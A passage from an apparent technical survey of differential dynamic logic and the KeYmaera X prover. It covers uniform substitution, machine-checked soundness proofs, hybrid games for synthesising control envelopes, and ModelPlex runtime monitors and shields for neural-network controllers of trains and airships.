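The algorithm needs to know which variables are free and which are bound. A variable is free in a condition if the condition's truth may depend on it, and a program binds the variables it may change. When the algorithm passes a box, it checks that the replacements for the symbols behind the box contain no free variable that the program inside the box binds. If they do, the substitution clashes and has no result. Here are four attempts to use the axiom above:

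| p | a | Resulting formula | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | `x := x - 1` | x ≥ 0 → [x := x − 1] x ≥ 0 | rejected |
| y ≥ 0 | `x := x - 1` | y ≥ 0 → [x := x − 1] y ≥ 0 | accepted |
| B > 0 | `ctrl; plant` | B > 0 → [ctrl; plant] B > 0 | accepted |
| x ≥ 0 | `x := x + 1` | x ≥ 0 → [x := x + 1] x ≥ 0 | rejected |

The first formula is false at x = 0, because the assignment changes x to −1. The algorithm rejects it because the program binds x and x is free in the replacement for p. This error is called capture, where x refers to the old value before the arrow but to the new value after the box. In the second row, the program still binds x, but the condition depends only on y. The step in the third row carries the assumption B > 0 from one control cycle of the symbolic train to the next.

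The last formula is true, but the algorithm rejects it because the algorithm checks only which variables occur, not what the program does to them. KeYmaera X can still prove this formula with the assignment axiom and some arithmetic. Such wrong rejections make proofs longer but never make them unsound.

Many axioms must allow conditions that do depend on changed variables, and they show this by giving the placeholder an argument. The assignment axiom is `[x := f]p(x) ↔ p(f)`. Suppose someone wants to use it for the assignment x := 1 and the condition x = 1. The correct replacement for p is "the argument equals 1", which gives

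```
[x := 1] x = 1   ↔   1 = 1
```

If the replacement is x = 1, which ignores the argument, the right side becomes x = 1. The formula would then be false whenever x is not already 1, and the algorithm rejects the replacement because x is bound.

Some old side conditions now follow from the way an axiom is written. The axiom for ghost variables adds an equation of the form y' = f(x)·y + g(x), where the replacements for f and g must not mention y. Adding y' = y², which could cut the motion short, would require replacing f(x) with y. That substitution clashes because the axiom binds y. The prover therefore needs no separate code to check that ghost equations are linear.

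This is sound because an axiom is true for every possible meaning of its placeholders. In particular, `p → [a]p` is true if p means y ≥ 0 and a means x := x − 1. Replacing the placeholders with these meanings doesn't change the formula's truth, as long as p means the same thing in both places. In the rejected example, p means different things in the two places because x has changed in between.

The algorithm must still determine the free variables correctly, and it is easy to miss one. In the formula [x := 1 ∪ y := 2] x ≥ 1, x is free even though the program binds it, because x keeps its initial value if the second branch runs. If the algorithm missed this, it would allow substituting the formula for p and x := 0 for a. The prover would then accept a falsehood, since the formula is true at x = 5 but false after x := 0. Platzer therefore removes a variable from the free ones only if the program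 writes to it on every path. KeYmaera X handles such cases in one place, whereas a prover that uses schemata has to handle them in the code for each rule.

A few schemata do not fit this form. The Barcan schema, which moves "for all x" inside a box, requires that x not occur in the program. No placeholder for a program can express this restriction. Platzer left the schema out, and a completeness result for differential game logic implies that dL does not need it.

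That logic describes hybrid games, in which two opposing players make the choices, and KeYmaera X can also prove claims about these games. *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic* extends the method to formulas stating that every run of one program is also a run of another. For a restricted class of hybrid programs, an algorithm can decide whether such a formula is true.

### Machine-checked proofs of the calculus

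The kernel can follow its rules exactly and still prove falsehoods if a rule is wrong. Platzer proved the rules sound on paper. *Formally Verified Differential Dynamic Logic* (Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues, 2017) then presented soundness proofs of the calculus checked by two proof assistants, Isabelle and Coq. The Isabelle version has 14,614 lines, and the Coq version has 9,364 lines of specifications and 16,406 lines of proofs.

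The work exposed a bug in KeYmaera X. The kernel can rename a variable, for example from x to y, but only if this does not mix it up with another variable. In dL, the rate of change x' is a variable in its own right, and the kernel's check had overlooked it. The kernel would therefore have accepted this step:

```
from   [x := x'] x = x'   to   [y := x'] y = y'
```

The first formula is always true. The second is false if x' is 1 and y' is 2, because y is then 1. No existing KeYmaera X code depended on the bug, and adding the missing condition fixed it. But since the bug was in the kernel, the LCF design did not protect against it.

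Bohrer and colleagues point out that renaming was the only part of the kernel without a proof on paper, and the only part where they found a bug. This is some evidence that the paper proofs had prevented other bugs, though one bug is a small sample.

In 2017 the formal proofs still covered only part of the sequent calculus, the kernel's rules for "and", "or" and "implies", and did not cover ghost variables for systems of several differential equations. The Coq version proved only one direction of the ghost axiom, because the Coq library lacked a standard theorem on the existence of solutions, which the Isabelle library had. A ghost proof uses the missing direction to get back to the original system, as in the argument that the coasting train never stops.

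The proofs also cover only the calculus, not the Scala code that implements it. If a programmer mistyped an axiom in the kernel, both proofs would still be correct. To guard against such mistakes, Fulton and colleagues kept the axioms in the code close to their published form so that people can compare the two.

### Errors outside the kernel

KeYmaera X normally accepts its arithmetic solvers' results without checking them, so an error outside the kernel can still make a proof wrong. For example, the earlier faulty guard, d > 0.5v + v²/8, ignores the speed gained during the cycle. If the solver wrongly reported that the open goal in this guard's proof was true, KeYmaera X would accept the guard as safe, and the finished proof would show no sign of the error.

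KeYmaera X saves the arithmetic facts with the proof, so a second solver can recheck them and would probably find a mistake made by the first. A verified solver would remove the need to trust an unverified one on the problems it can handle. Solvers for differential equations no longer have to be trusted, because KeYmaera X treats their output as a suggestion and proves from the axioms that it is a solution.

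A parser error would change the meaning of the theorem. If the parser dropped the square in v²/8, the prover might correctly prove a formula that the user didn't write. KeYmaera X therefore prints the formula it has read, parses the printed text again and checks that the result is the same. It treats the printed formula as the one it has proved, so a user who compares this formula with the input file would notice the missing square. A mistake that the parser and the printer share could still go undetected. For example, if both treated 8 − 4 − 2 as 8 − (4 − 2), the printed text would look right, but its value inside the prover would be 6 instead of 2.

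The kernel also depends on the Scala compiler and the computer that runs it. Fulton and colleagues compare this to Isabelle's dependence on the language Standard ML. If a neural network drives the train, we must also trust the tool that checks the network.

No prover can detect that a model doesn't match reality. Suppose the real brakes deliver only 3 m/s² instead of the 4 m/s² in the model. The guard G permits acceleration when the train is 20.5 m from the stopping point and moving at 10 m/s. Half a second later, the train is 15.25 m from the point and moving at 11 m/s. With these brakes it needs 20.17 m to stop, so it passes the point at about 5.4 m/s. The theorem is still true because it only covers trains that brake at 4 m/s². Only measurements of the real train or an accident would reveal the error.

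### Rechecking a finished proof

A separate program can check a proof without trusting the Scala kernel if it has a record of every step. *A Logic of Proofs for Differential Dynamic Logic* (Fulton and Platzer, 2016) extends dL with proof terms, which are written representations of deductions. For the train's choice step, such a record would name the choice axiom and list what replaces each placeholder. The checker then only has to repeat the steps, without searching for invariants or trying several tactics.

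Bohrer and colleagues built checkers for proof terms in both Isabelle and Coq, and proved that the checkers accept only valid conclusions. They tested the checkers on small examples, including a proof that a car with nonnegative speed and acceleration never rolls backwards. According to *KeYmaera X Verification*, an exporter and a verified checker based on the Isabelle version have since been used to check safety proofs of whole systems. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes a project that uses such a checker and also compiles controllers to verified machine code.

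Someone who rechecks a proof in Isabelle has to trust the definition of dL written in Isabelle and Isabelle's core, which is about five times as large as the KeYmaera X kernel. Bohrer and colleagues acknowledge that each verified kernel therefore depends on more code than the original. They argue that the kernels together are still more trustworthy, because a mistake would have to go unnoticed in all of them.

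When the 2017 checkers recheck a proof, they leave its arithmetic facts as open goals or take them as axioms, so someone still has to prove those facts in Isabelle or Coq. For the train with the faulty guard, one of these facts would be false, so the attempt to prove it would fail and expose the solver's mistake.

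## Adversarial environments and the synthesis of envelopes by games

A proof checker can confirm that an envelope is safe, but someone has to design the envelope first, and the box formula helps little with the design. An engineer might remove the guard G from the train's controller and ask from which states the train is safe. The formula `[((a := 2 ∪ a := -4); plant)*] d > 0` is false in every state, because one of its runs accelerates until the train passes the stopping point, even though a sensible controller would brake. The diamond formula is too weak, because it is true if a single run ends safely, even one that depends on favorable wind or a favorable move by another train. The engineer needs to know whether the controller can choose its actions so that the train stays safe whatever the environment does.

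### Games on hybrid programs

A hybrid game is a hybrid program in which two opposed players, Angel and Demon, resolve the choices. *Differential Game Logic* (Platzer, 2014) obtains these games by adding one operator to hybrid programs, the dual αᵈ, which is the game α with the players' roles swapped. The players choose which branch runs, how long a differential equation runs and how often a loop repeats. Angel makes all these choices outside a dual, and Demon makes them inside one. The abbreviation α ∩ β denotes Demon's choice between α and β.

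The two modalities now refer to strategies. ⟨α⟩P is true in a state if Angel has a winning strategy, a way of making her choices that leads to P whatever Demon does. [α]P is true if Demon has a strategy that leads to P whatever Angel does. In a program without duals Demon has no choices, so [α]P still means that P holds after all runs. A player who fails a test loses immediately. For Angel's tests this matches the old meaning, in which a failed test discards the run and so cannot make a box formula false.

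Because safety claims are box formulas, Demon plays the controller here and Angel plays the environment. Some papers reverse these roles, including *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*.

Kabra and colleagues give a small example. Demon sets v to 1 or −1, and Angel then decides how long x' = v runs. Demon wins if x is not 0 at the end:

```
    [(v := 1 ∩ v := -1); { x' = v }]  x ≠ 0
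↔   (for all t >= 0:  x + t ≠ 0)   or   (for all t >= 0:  x - t ≠ 0)
↔   x > 0   or   x < 0
↔   x ≠ 0
```

From x = 3, Demon picks v = 1, and from x = −3, he picks v = −1, so x moves away from 0 however long Angel lets the motion run. From x = 0, Angel wins by stopping the motion immediately. Demon's choice produces an "or" because he needs only one winning value of v. If Angel chose v instead, the "or" would become an "and", and no state satisfies both x > 0 and x < 0.

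The same change repairs the question about the train:

```
[((a := 2 ∩ a := -4); plant)*]  d > 0
```

Demon now drives, while Angel decides how many cycles to run and when each one ends, with each cycle lasting at most half a second. Since Angel may stop the game after any cycle, Demon must keep d positive throughout, so the formula still expresses infinite-time safety. Assuming v ≥ 0, the formula is true exactly when d > v²/8.

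Platzer proves that from every state exactly one of the players has a winning strategy. So from any state where no controller can keep the train safe, the environment has a strategy that makes the train overrun. But finding out who wins can be difficult. One could start with the unsafe states, add those from which Angel can force an unsafe state within one cycle, and repeat. For some hybrid games, states remain to be added even after infinitely many rounds, which cannot happen with hybrid systems.

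The opponent in such a game need not be hostile. Platzer distinguishes true competition, such as a match between two teams of football robots, from analytic competition, in which an engineer assumes the worst because nobody knows what another robot will do.

### When both sides act continuously

In a hybrid game, nobody can intervene while a differential equation runs, except to end it. This suits a computer that decides twice a second, but turbulence can change at any moment. A differential game lets both players influence the motion continuously. Platzer (2015), in *Differential Hybrid Games*, adds such games to the logic and uses an airship as the main example. At a fixed height, its position x changes according to

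```
x'  =  w + p·y + r·z        Demon chooses y, Angel chooses z
```

Here w is the wind, p is the greatest speed the propeller can produce, and r is the greatest speed of the local turbulence. Demon chooses the vector y and Angel chooses the vector z, each of length at most 1. At each moment Demon must choose y before he knows z, since a pilot cannot predict turbulence.

If the turbulence is stronger than the propeller, the pilot cannot control the airship. If the propeller is stronger than the wind and turbulence together, the pilot can always avoid an obstacle by flying directly away from it. Between these extremes, the pilot has to manoeuvre early. Platzer's illustration uses propeller strength p = 0.75 and turbulence strength r = 0.5, with winds stronger than either. A loop around the differential game lets Angel change the wind from time to time and put a new obstacle in the way, provided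 she passes a test C that prevents obstacles from appearing too late to avoid.

The traditional way to solve a differential game is to turn it into a partial differential equation and solve that numerically. According to Platzer, researchers took several decades to establish the correct relation between the games and these equations. He also found a circular argument in one published correctness proof, and its authors confirmed the circularity. A prover that relied on this method would need a verified numerical solver with verified error bounds.

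Differential game invariants avoid solving the equation. To prove that q ≥ c stays true, it is enough to show that in every state Demon has some y for which the derivative of q is at least 0 for every z. This is a question about real arithmetic with one "there exists" and one "for all", and it can be answered without knowing the airship's path.

Suppose the wind blows to the right at speed 1 towards a round obstacle of radius c, centred at the origin. The airship is directly upwind, at a distance L from the centre. Flying against the wind does not work, because the airship could still drift towards the obstacle at 1 + 0.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Consider instead

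```
q  =  0.968·x2 - 0.25·x1
```

where x1 is the position along the wind and x2 the position across it. This measures how far the airship is from the centre in a direction that points mostly sideways and slightly upwind. If the propeller pushes in that direction, the wind changes q at a rate of −0.25, the propeller adds 0.75, and the turbulence takes away at most 0.5. The sum is never negative, so q ≥ c is an invariant, and it keeps the airship outside the obstacle. At the start q is 0.25L, so the airship is safe if L is at least 4c. From any closer, turbulence that always opposes the propeller leaves the pilot a speed of only 0.25 for getting out of the way, which is too little. The pilot therefore has to notice an obstacle with a radius of 10 m at least 40 m from its centre. Without turbulence, about 13 m would be enough.

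### A network trained in random wind

Teuber and colleagues trained a neural network to steer an airship of this kind. They first converted Platzer's game into an ordinary dL claim and proved it, which gave them an envelope. They then trained the network by reinforcement learning, sampling the turbulence from a uniform distribution. After 1.4 million training steps, the network steered the airship for 30,000 time steps without a crash.

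This led them to expect that the network would be safe or nearly so, but checking its decisions against the envelope revealed potentially unsafe actions over large parts of the input space. The analysis took 4.1 hours and found concrete counterexamples in 72 regions. Some of the other regions it flagged may be false alarms, because the solver used to confirm them had a time limit of four seconds.

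The crash-free test and the failed proof are compatible, because the unsafe actions lead to a crash only after particular sequences of gusts. If the simulator draws a new direction at every step, the chance that ten gusts in a row fall in one given quarter of the compass is less than one in a million. A test of 30,000 steps would probably not include such a sequence. Real gusts often persist in one direction, so such sequences could be much more common outdoors.

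The experiment shows that good average performance in random wind was poor evidence of safety in the worst case. A larger test with the same random wind would have had the same weakness. The result does not show that the network would crash often in real weather. An action is outside the envelope if some permitted turbulence could then cause a collision, and the analysis does not estimate how likely that turbulence is.

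### What a worst-case opponent costs

Planning for the worst case makes the controller more cautious. Suppose two trains travel one behind the other at 10 m/s, and the rear train is about to accelerate for one cycle. If the front train could stop instantly at any moment, the gap would have to be more than 20.375 m, the same as for a fixed stopping point. If the front train can brake at no more than 4 m/s², it covers at least 12.5 m before it stops, so a gap of more than 7.875 m is enough.

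A single assumption about the opponent's brakes therefore recovers 12.5 m. In the game, this assumption is a test that Angel must pass after choosing the front train's braking rate. But the theorem no longer covers a front train that violates it. If the gap is 8 m and the front train brakes at 8 m/s², the rear train hits it at 7 m/s, even though the rear train's controller stayed inside the envelope.

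Measuring the disturbance can also recover some of the loss. Take the earlier train, whose acceleration may differ from the command by up to 0.5 m/s² in each cycle. If the controller has to act first, it must assume the worst and needs more than 23.39 m to accelerate when travelling at 10 m/s. If it can measure the disturbance for the coming cycle before it decides, and the disturbance slows the train by 0.5 m/s², then 21.70 m is enough. In the program, the only difference is whether Angel's assignment comes before or after Demon's choice. If the program puts Demon's choice first but the real controller has no such sensor, the proof applies to a better-informed controller than the real one.

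Timing assumptions are equally powerful. The airship's test C requires obstacles to appear early enough, and Platzer also assumes that they are far enough apart for the pilot to deal with one at a time. But if C were too strict for any obstacle to pass, the safety claim would be vacuously true.

Some caution comes from using a two-player game, which treats the wind and the front train as one opponent that coordinates them perfectly, however unlikely such coordination is. *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (2026) extends the logic to a third player.

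### Filling in the blanks of an envelope

The train model comes from CESAR, an algorithm that uses games to design envelopes. An engineer writes down the possible actions, the plant and the safety condition, but leaves blanks for the initial condition and the guard of each action. According to Kabra and colleagues, most engineers can specify the first three, but finding the conditions that make a controller safe requires insight into control.

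A solution must be safe and always leave an action available, as before, but putting "false" in the first blank meets both conditions by never letting the system start. CESAR therefore looks for the solution that covers the most starting states and, among those, the one with the most permissive guards. Two formulas describe it exactly:

```
I    =   [((act1 ∩ act2 ∩ ...); plant)*]  safe
Gi   =   [acti; plant]  I
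```

The first formula holds in the states from which Demon can keep the system safe forever by choosing among the actions. These states form the largest controllable invariant, the largest set of safe states from each of which some action keeps the system in the set for another cycle. The second formula generalizes the ideal guard from the train proof to any action.

A controller cannot use these formulas directly, because it would have to solve a game before every decision. CESAR replaces the game with one that is easier to solve and at least as hard for Demon to win. If Demon can win the replacement from a state, Demon can also win the original from that state, so the result is safe, although it may leave out some winning states.

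The first replacement makes Demon commit to one action forever. The loop then disappears, since repeating "brake, then move for up to half a second" has the same effect as braking once and moving for any length of time. This works only for actions that have no further effect when repeated. Setting a to −4 qualifies, but reducing a by 1 in every cycle does not. For the train, the new game is

```
[(a := 2 ∩ a := -4); { d' = -v, v' = a  &  v >= 0 }]  d > 0
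```

Accelerating forever is never safe, and braking forever is safe exactly when d > v²/8. The disjunction of these two conditions is the invariant J, which a person had to supply in the earlier proof. Requiring one cycle of acceleration to preserve J gives the guard G, by the same calculation as before, and the guard for braking is "true".

Other systems are safe only if the action changes. Kabra and colleagues describe a robot that moves at a constant speed in a horizontal corridor and can go only left or down. The corridor ends at a wall on the left, and a little before the wall, a second corridor leads down from it without end. A robot that commits to one action forever is safe only in the downward corridor. The second replacement therefore lets Demon change actions a limited number of times. With each action, he announces how long he wants to wait before the next one, and Angel may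 delay Demon's turn by up to one cycle.

With one change allowed, the robot is also safe to the right of the junction, if it cannot cross the junction's whole width between two decisions. At 1 m/s with half-second cycles, it travels 0.5 m between decisions, so it will always make one inside a junction 1 m wide. At 3 m/s it could travel 1.5 m and pass the junction without making a decision inside it. Allowing a second change adds no new states, from which CESAR infers that further changes will not help either. This method does not work for a car that must circle a race track at constant speed, because the car has to keep changing direction forever.

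### How good the synthesised envelopes are

To show that an invariant is the largest possible, one has to prove that the environment wins from every state outside it. For the train, this means proving that no mixture of braking and acceleration can keep the train safe when d ≤ v²/8. CESAR's test compares two copies of the system, one that always uses the same action and one that may use any. If the first copy is never less safe than the second, analysing that one action is enough. Braking is such an action for the train, and the derivation of J showed that braking fails from every state outside J.

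Kabra and colleagues tried CESAR on eight problems and checked every result with KeYmaera X, which proved all of them safe:

| Problem | Synthesis | Check | Shown optimal | Needs a change of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train | 14 s | 9 s | yes | no |
| sled | 20 s | 8 s | yes | no |
| intersection | 49 s | 44 s | yes | no |
| parachute | 46 s | 8 s | no | no |
| curvebot | 26 s | 9 s | no | no |
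| coolant | 49 s | 20 s | yes | yes |
| corridor | 20 s | 8 s | yes | yes |
| power station | 26 s | 17 s | yes | yes |

The synthesis was automatic, but the researchers tested optimality by hand. The two problems without an optimality result have differential equations with no solution in real arithmetic. For these, CESAR relies on invariants from Pegasus, which are safe but may exclude states from which a controller could still succeed. The problems are also small, and quantifier elimination limits how well the method scales. One problem timed out after 20 minutes, but took 26 seconds once the researchers simplified formulas between the steps.

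CESAR accepts only problems written as a loop with a finite list of actions and a clock. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to all hybrid games, with Angel as the controller. The method assigns each part of the game a formula that describes states from which the controller can win the rest of the game. At each choice, the controller may take any option whose formula is true.

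In the introductory example, x must stay positive. In each round the controller can either add a to v any number of times, or reduce v by 1 and then set a to any value. The environment then runs x' = v for any length of time. The controller must leave v nonnegative, because otherwise the environment could continue until x reached 0. If x > 0, the first option is therefore safe when v ≥ 0 or a > 0, and the second when v ≥ 1. At v = −3 and a = 2, the controller must take the first option and add a at least twice.

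Like CESAR, the method requires that at least one option is always open. It also requires that a loop the controller controls can end. This matters for event-triggered control, where the controller decides when to interrupt the plant and could otherwise "win" by interrupting infinitely often in finite time. In the event-triggered train model, every round must therefore last at least one unit of time.

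The new method solved five problems that do not fit CESAR's template, in 21 to 233 seconds. One of them, in which a car follows another that may brake suddenly, took 91 seconds. In another, a surgical robot must damp whatever force the surgeon applies to keep the instrument within set boundaries. On CESAR's own eight problems, the two tools took about the same time. The 2025 paper reports longer times for CESAR than the original paper did (for example, 312 seconds instead of 49 for the coolant problem), so only times from the same paper are comparable.

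The results were weaker on 25 problems in which a quadcopter must reach a target between randomly placed obstacles. The new method solved 17 and ran out of time on eight, while NYCS, an older tool for games on hybrid automata, solved all 25. But NYCS needs a number for every parameter, whereas the new method can leave A, B and T as symbols and produce one envelope for all trains. Kabra and colleagues chose examples with difficult control decisions and fairly simple motion to avoid overloading the algebra software, so the times are weak evidence about machines with complicated dynamics.

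A most permissive set of formulas provably always exists, but no algorithm can always decide whether a given state satisfies such a formula. The implementation therefore accepts only formulas built from polynomial comparisons, without quantifiers or modalities. This restriction can make the solution less permissive, but it lets a controller evaluate the resulting guards quickly at runtime.

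## Turning a proof into a runtime check

One way to keep a network inside the envelope is to check every decision while the train runs. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such checks from the verified model and proves them correct.

The check has to reject an unsafe command to accelerate before the motors receive it. Checking only d > 0 gives an alarm after the train has already overrun. Checking only the invariant d > v²/8 also gives an alarm too late. The train in the first example, 20 m from the stopping point at 10 m/s, satisfies the invariant, but one cycle of acceleration makes an overrun unavoidable.

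### Deriving the monitor

ModelPlex starts from the question whether some run of the verified model leads from the old state to the new one. With d⁺, v⁺, a⁺ and t⁺ for the new values, this is a diamond formula:

```
⟨(ctrl; plant)*⟩ (d = d⁺ and v = v⁺ and a = a⁺ and t = t⁺)
```

If the runtime check is true for two measured states, a run of the model connects them, and the box formula already covers that run. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes the new state as inheriting the safety proof.

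A computer can't easily evaluate this formula while the train moves, because it contains a loop and a differential equation. However, any formula that implies it is also a correct monitor, so a proof can replace it step by step with something simpler. For the train's controller, with E for the four equations, the steps are:

```
     ⟨(ctrl; plant)*⟩ E
⇐    ⟨ctrl; plant⟩ E                                  run one cycle
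⇐    ⟨ctrl; t := 0⟩ (E and t <= 0.5 and v >= 0)       let no time pass
↔    ((a⁺ = 2 and G) or a⁺ = -4)                      choice, test,
     and d⁺ = d and v⁺ = v and t⁺ = 0 and v >= 0      assignment
```

The two one-way steps are sound because a loop may run exactly once and a differential equation may run for zero seconds, provided its evolution domain holds. The result is a controller monitor, a formula over the state before and after a control decision that is true only if the envelope permits the decision. Its core is

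```
a⁺ = -4   or   ( a⁺ = 2  and  d > 0.5v + 0.25 + (v + 1)²/8 )
```

The remaining conditions require that the decision reset the clock and leave position and speed unchanged. Checking them would catch software that overwrites a stored measurement.

KeYmaera X performs these steps automatically. It applies dL's axioms until only arithmetic is left, then discards the conditions that always hold. The monitor checks the remaining conditions against the measured values in every cycle. Mitsch and Platzer prove that this synthesis always succeeds if the controller and plant contain no further loops and the differential equations have solutions in real arithmetic.

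### Checking each decision

At 10 m/s, G requires more than 20.375 m. If the network commands acceleration at 21 m, the monitor is true and the command goes to the motors. At 20 m, the monitor is false, so the computer discards the command and brakes. The train stops after 12.5 m, with 7.5 m to spare.

A shield combines a controller monitor with a fallback action that replaces any decision the monitor rejects. It sits between the controller and the actuators and, in Platzer's description, has a veto. The fallback must itself pass the monitor in every state that satisfies the invariant. For the train, braking meets this condition because the braking branch has no guard. The train must also start inside the invariant. If it starts outside, for example at 12 m and 10 m/s, the monitor accepts braking but the train still overruns.

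The shield needs only the values before and after each decision, so the controller can be a black box. Engineers can retrain the network without changing the monitor or the proof. Maderbacher and colleagues (2023) point out that developers increasingly keep changing controllers after deployment. Engineers can also train a network with a shield active, or prove in advance that the network satisfies the monitor formula.

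A monitor rejects any action the envelope does not list, even a safe one. At 30 m the train could safely accelerate at 1 m/s², but the model only contains the accelerations 2 and −4 m/s², so the shield would brake fully. A network with a continuous output would trigger the brakes in almost every cycle, so it needs an envelope that allows a range of actions. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), for example, a car's controller sets its velocity directly. The monitor accepts any new velocity v⁺ with p + Tv⁺ > 0, where p is the car's position and T is the longest time until the next decision. This keeps p positive for the whole cycle.

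### Checking the motion

The controller monitor cannot detect weak brakes or a faulty distance sensor. For this, Mitsch and Platzer derive a model monitor, which also tests whether the measured motion fits the plant. The derivation is the same except that it solves the differential equation instead of skipping it. For a train that has been accelerating, the result is:

```
d > 0.5v + 0.25 + (v + 1)²/8   and   a⁺ = 2
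and  v⁺ = v + 2t⁺   and   d⁺ = d - vt⁺ - t⁺²
and  0 <= t⁺ <= 0.5   and   v >= 0   and   v⁺ >= 0
```

Such a formula is easy to get wrong when written by hand. For example, one might translate the assignment `t := 0` in the program into the condition t⁺ = 0, which is correct for the controller monitor but wrong here, because time passes after the assignment.

From 21 m and 10 m/s, the model predicts a speed of 11 m/s and a distance of 15.75 m after half a second. Suppose the speed reading matches but the distance reading is 15.0 m. No run of the model ends there, so the monitor is false. The fault may be in the motion or in the sensor, but the model is wrong either way because it assumes that both are exact. If the reading is correct, the train is already outside the invariant, which requires more than 15.125 m at this speed. Even with full braking, the train will pass the stopping point at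 1 m/s.

With exact equations, a reading of 15.74 m would also raise an alarm. One remedy is to include the expected errors in the verified model. If the acceleration may differ from the command by up to 0.5 m/s², the monitor has to determine whether some acceleration between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s² explains the readings. Quantifier elimination removes the word "some" in advance and leaves:

```
1.5t⁺ <= v⁺ - v <= 2.5t⁺   and   d⁺ = d - (v + v⁺)t⁺/2
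```

Readings of 11.2 m/s and 15.7 m then pass. Sensor errors need similar treatment.

Another remedy is to check only the facts that the safety proof uses. For the accelerating train, these are the evolution domain and the cut C, which at the end of a full cycle requires d⁺ > (v⁺)²/8. A reading of 15.5 m passes this check, but 15.0 m fails. This check avoids many false alarms but warns later. The exact monitor rejects 15.5 m while the train can still stop, whereas the looser check gives no alarm at the end of a cycle until the train has left the invariant.

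Before a command goes to the motors, a prediction monitor checks that every state the train could reach by the next decision satisfies the invariant, even if the motion deviates from the model by a bounded amount. Suppose again that the acceleration can be off by 0.5 m/s². In the worst case, the train covers 5.31 m in the next cycle and reaches 11.25 m/s, from which it needs 15.82 m to stop. Acceleration therefore requires more than 21.13 m of remaining distance. With 21 m remaining, the prediction monitor rejects a command that the controller monitor accepts.

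The bound on the deviation is needed because the sensors measure the state only at certain moments. If the motion could deviate without limit between two readings, no controller could guarantee safety.

### What holds after an alarm

The three alarms come with different guarantees:

| Alarm | What has happened | What remains guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| controller monitor | the network chose an action outside the envelope, and the motors have not received it | the fallback is safe for as long as the plant follows the model |
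| prediction monitor | a permitted disturbance could take the train outside the invariant in the next cycle | the train is still inside the invariant, and the fallback keeps it there for the next cycle if it passes the same check |
| model monitor | the train has moved in a way the model does not allow | the proof no longer covers what follows; the train is still inside the invariant if the last prediction check passed and the disturbance stayed within its bound |

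The guarantee after a controller alarm assumes that the state satisfied the invariant when the network made its decision. Recovery is possible in this case because, as *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains, the computer can discard a wrong decision before it has any lasting physical effect, but the computer can't undo motion that has already happened.

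Braking is still the sensible response to a model alarm, but nobody has proved that it works. For example, with 15.5 m left and a speed of 11 m/s, the train can stop if its brakes deliver 4 m/s². But that braking rate comes from the model, and the alarm means that something in the model is wrong. Mitsch and Platzer recommend revising a model that causes frequent alarms.

A prediction monitor's guarantee is also limited because each check covers only one cycle. Suppose the train accelerates from just above 21.13 m with the worst disturbance, and the brakes then also fall short by 0.5 m/s². The train needs 18.08 m to stop but has only about 15.82 m. The verified model should therefore include any disturbance that can persist, which gives the stricter guard of 23.39 m derived earlier.

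Mitsch and Platzer illustrate the alarms with a simulated water tank whose controller runs every two seconds. After four seconds, the controller chose an inflow that would have made the tank overflow. The controller monitor rejected it immediately, and the fallback drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, slightly more water flowed in than the model allowed. The model monitor detected this at the next reading. The controller monitor could not, because the controller's choices were correct. The fallback kept the tank safe in this run because the disturbance was small.

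### The older Simplex architecture

Engineers used a similar arrangement long before ModelPlex. The Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues described in 1998, pairs an experimental controller with a highly reliable one and switches to the reliable one when something goes wrong. It was designed for upgrading control software while the system is running. A neural network can take the place of the experimental controller.

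Simplex does not prescribe how to find the switching condition or verify the reliable controller. According to Mitsch and Platzer, Simplex reacts to timing faults and to violations of the controller's specification, and several later versions assume that the physical system always follows the model. Such a version would raise no alarm at the reading of 15.0 m. ModelPlex adds a proved switching condition and checks whether the physical system follows the model. A ModelPlex monitor can serve as the switch in a Simplex system.

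### Size and cost of the monitors

Evaluating a monitor takes computation that grows linearly with the monitor's size, because the computer only inserts measured numbers into a finished formula. Quantifier elimination, the slow part, is finished before the train moves. Mitsch and Platzer measured size by counting arithmetic, comparison and logical operators. The table shows the controller monitors from KeYmaera X and from an earlier prototype based on KeYmaera.

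| System | KeYmaera X | Earlier prototype |
|---|---|---|
| water tank | 12 | 20 |
| cruise control | 78 | 84 |
| ground robot | 108 | 121 |
| speed limit control | 163 | 2,452 |

The earlier prototype split its proofs into branches, many of which repeated almost the same conditions. It then needed an unverified program to simplify the result, and rechecking the simplified monitor took far longer than generating it. KeYmaera X rewrites the formula in place and produces the correctness proof as it does so.

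The train's controller monitor has about 20 operators, so even a cheap processor should evaluate it in well under a millisecond. Model monitors are larger. KeYmaera X produced one with 58 operators for the water tank, and the earlier prototype produced one with 19,850 for speed limit control. The largest formula is still a small calculation for a modern processor, but it is too long for anyone to check by reading.

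### From the formula to machine code

A monitor formula uses real numbers, but a processor calculates with a limited number of digits. A rounding error near 20.375 m could make G appear true when it is false. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) describes a toolchain that carries the safety proof from the hybrid program to the machine code.

VeriPhy first builds a hybrid program called a sandbox around the untrusted controller. The sandbox checks the initial condition and then repeats this cycle:

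1. The untrusted controller proposes an action.
2. If the controller monitor is true, the action goes to the actuators. Otherwise, the fallback action does.
3. The sensors report the next state.
4. If the plant monitor is true, the cycle starts again. Otherwise, the sandbox reports a violation and hands control to emergency code written by the user.

The plant monitor is the looser kind of model monitor, which checks only the facts used in the safety proof. KeYmaera X proves that every run of the sandbox is safe. This proof does not cover the emergency code, because no fallback can guarantee safety once the physical assumptions have failed.

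VeriPhy then replaces each real number with an interval between two 32-bit integers. A comparison between intervals can be true, false or unknown. Suppose the train's computer stores distances in whole centimetres, and the actual distance is 20.376 m. Both this value and the required 20.375 m are stored as the interval from 20.37 to 20.38 m, so the comparison is unknown. The sandbox treats "unknown" like "false", and the train brakes although it could have accelerated. If a result is too large for 32 bits, the bound becomes infinite, so an overflow can't make an unsafe action look safe. Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that whenever the interval calculation gives "true", the formula is also true for the real numbers.

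The last step translates the sandbox into CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and then into machine code for ARM or x64 processors. A separate checker rechecks the KeYmaera X proofs, which have around 200,000 steps. Bohrer and colleagues estimated that checking them inside Isabelle/HOL would take days, so they compiled the checker, which needed 6.5 seconds for their example.

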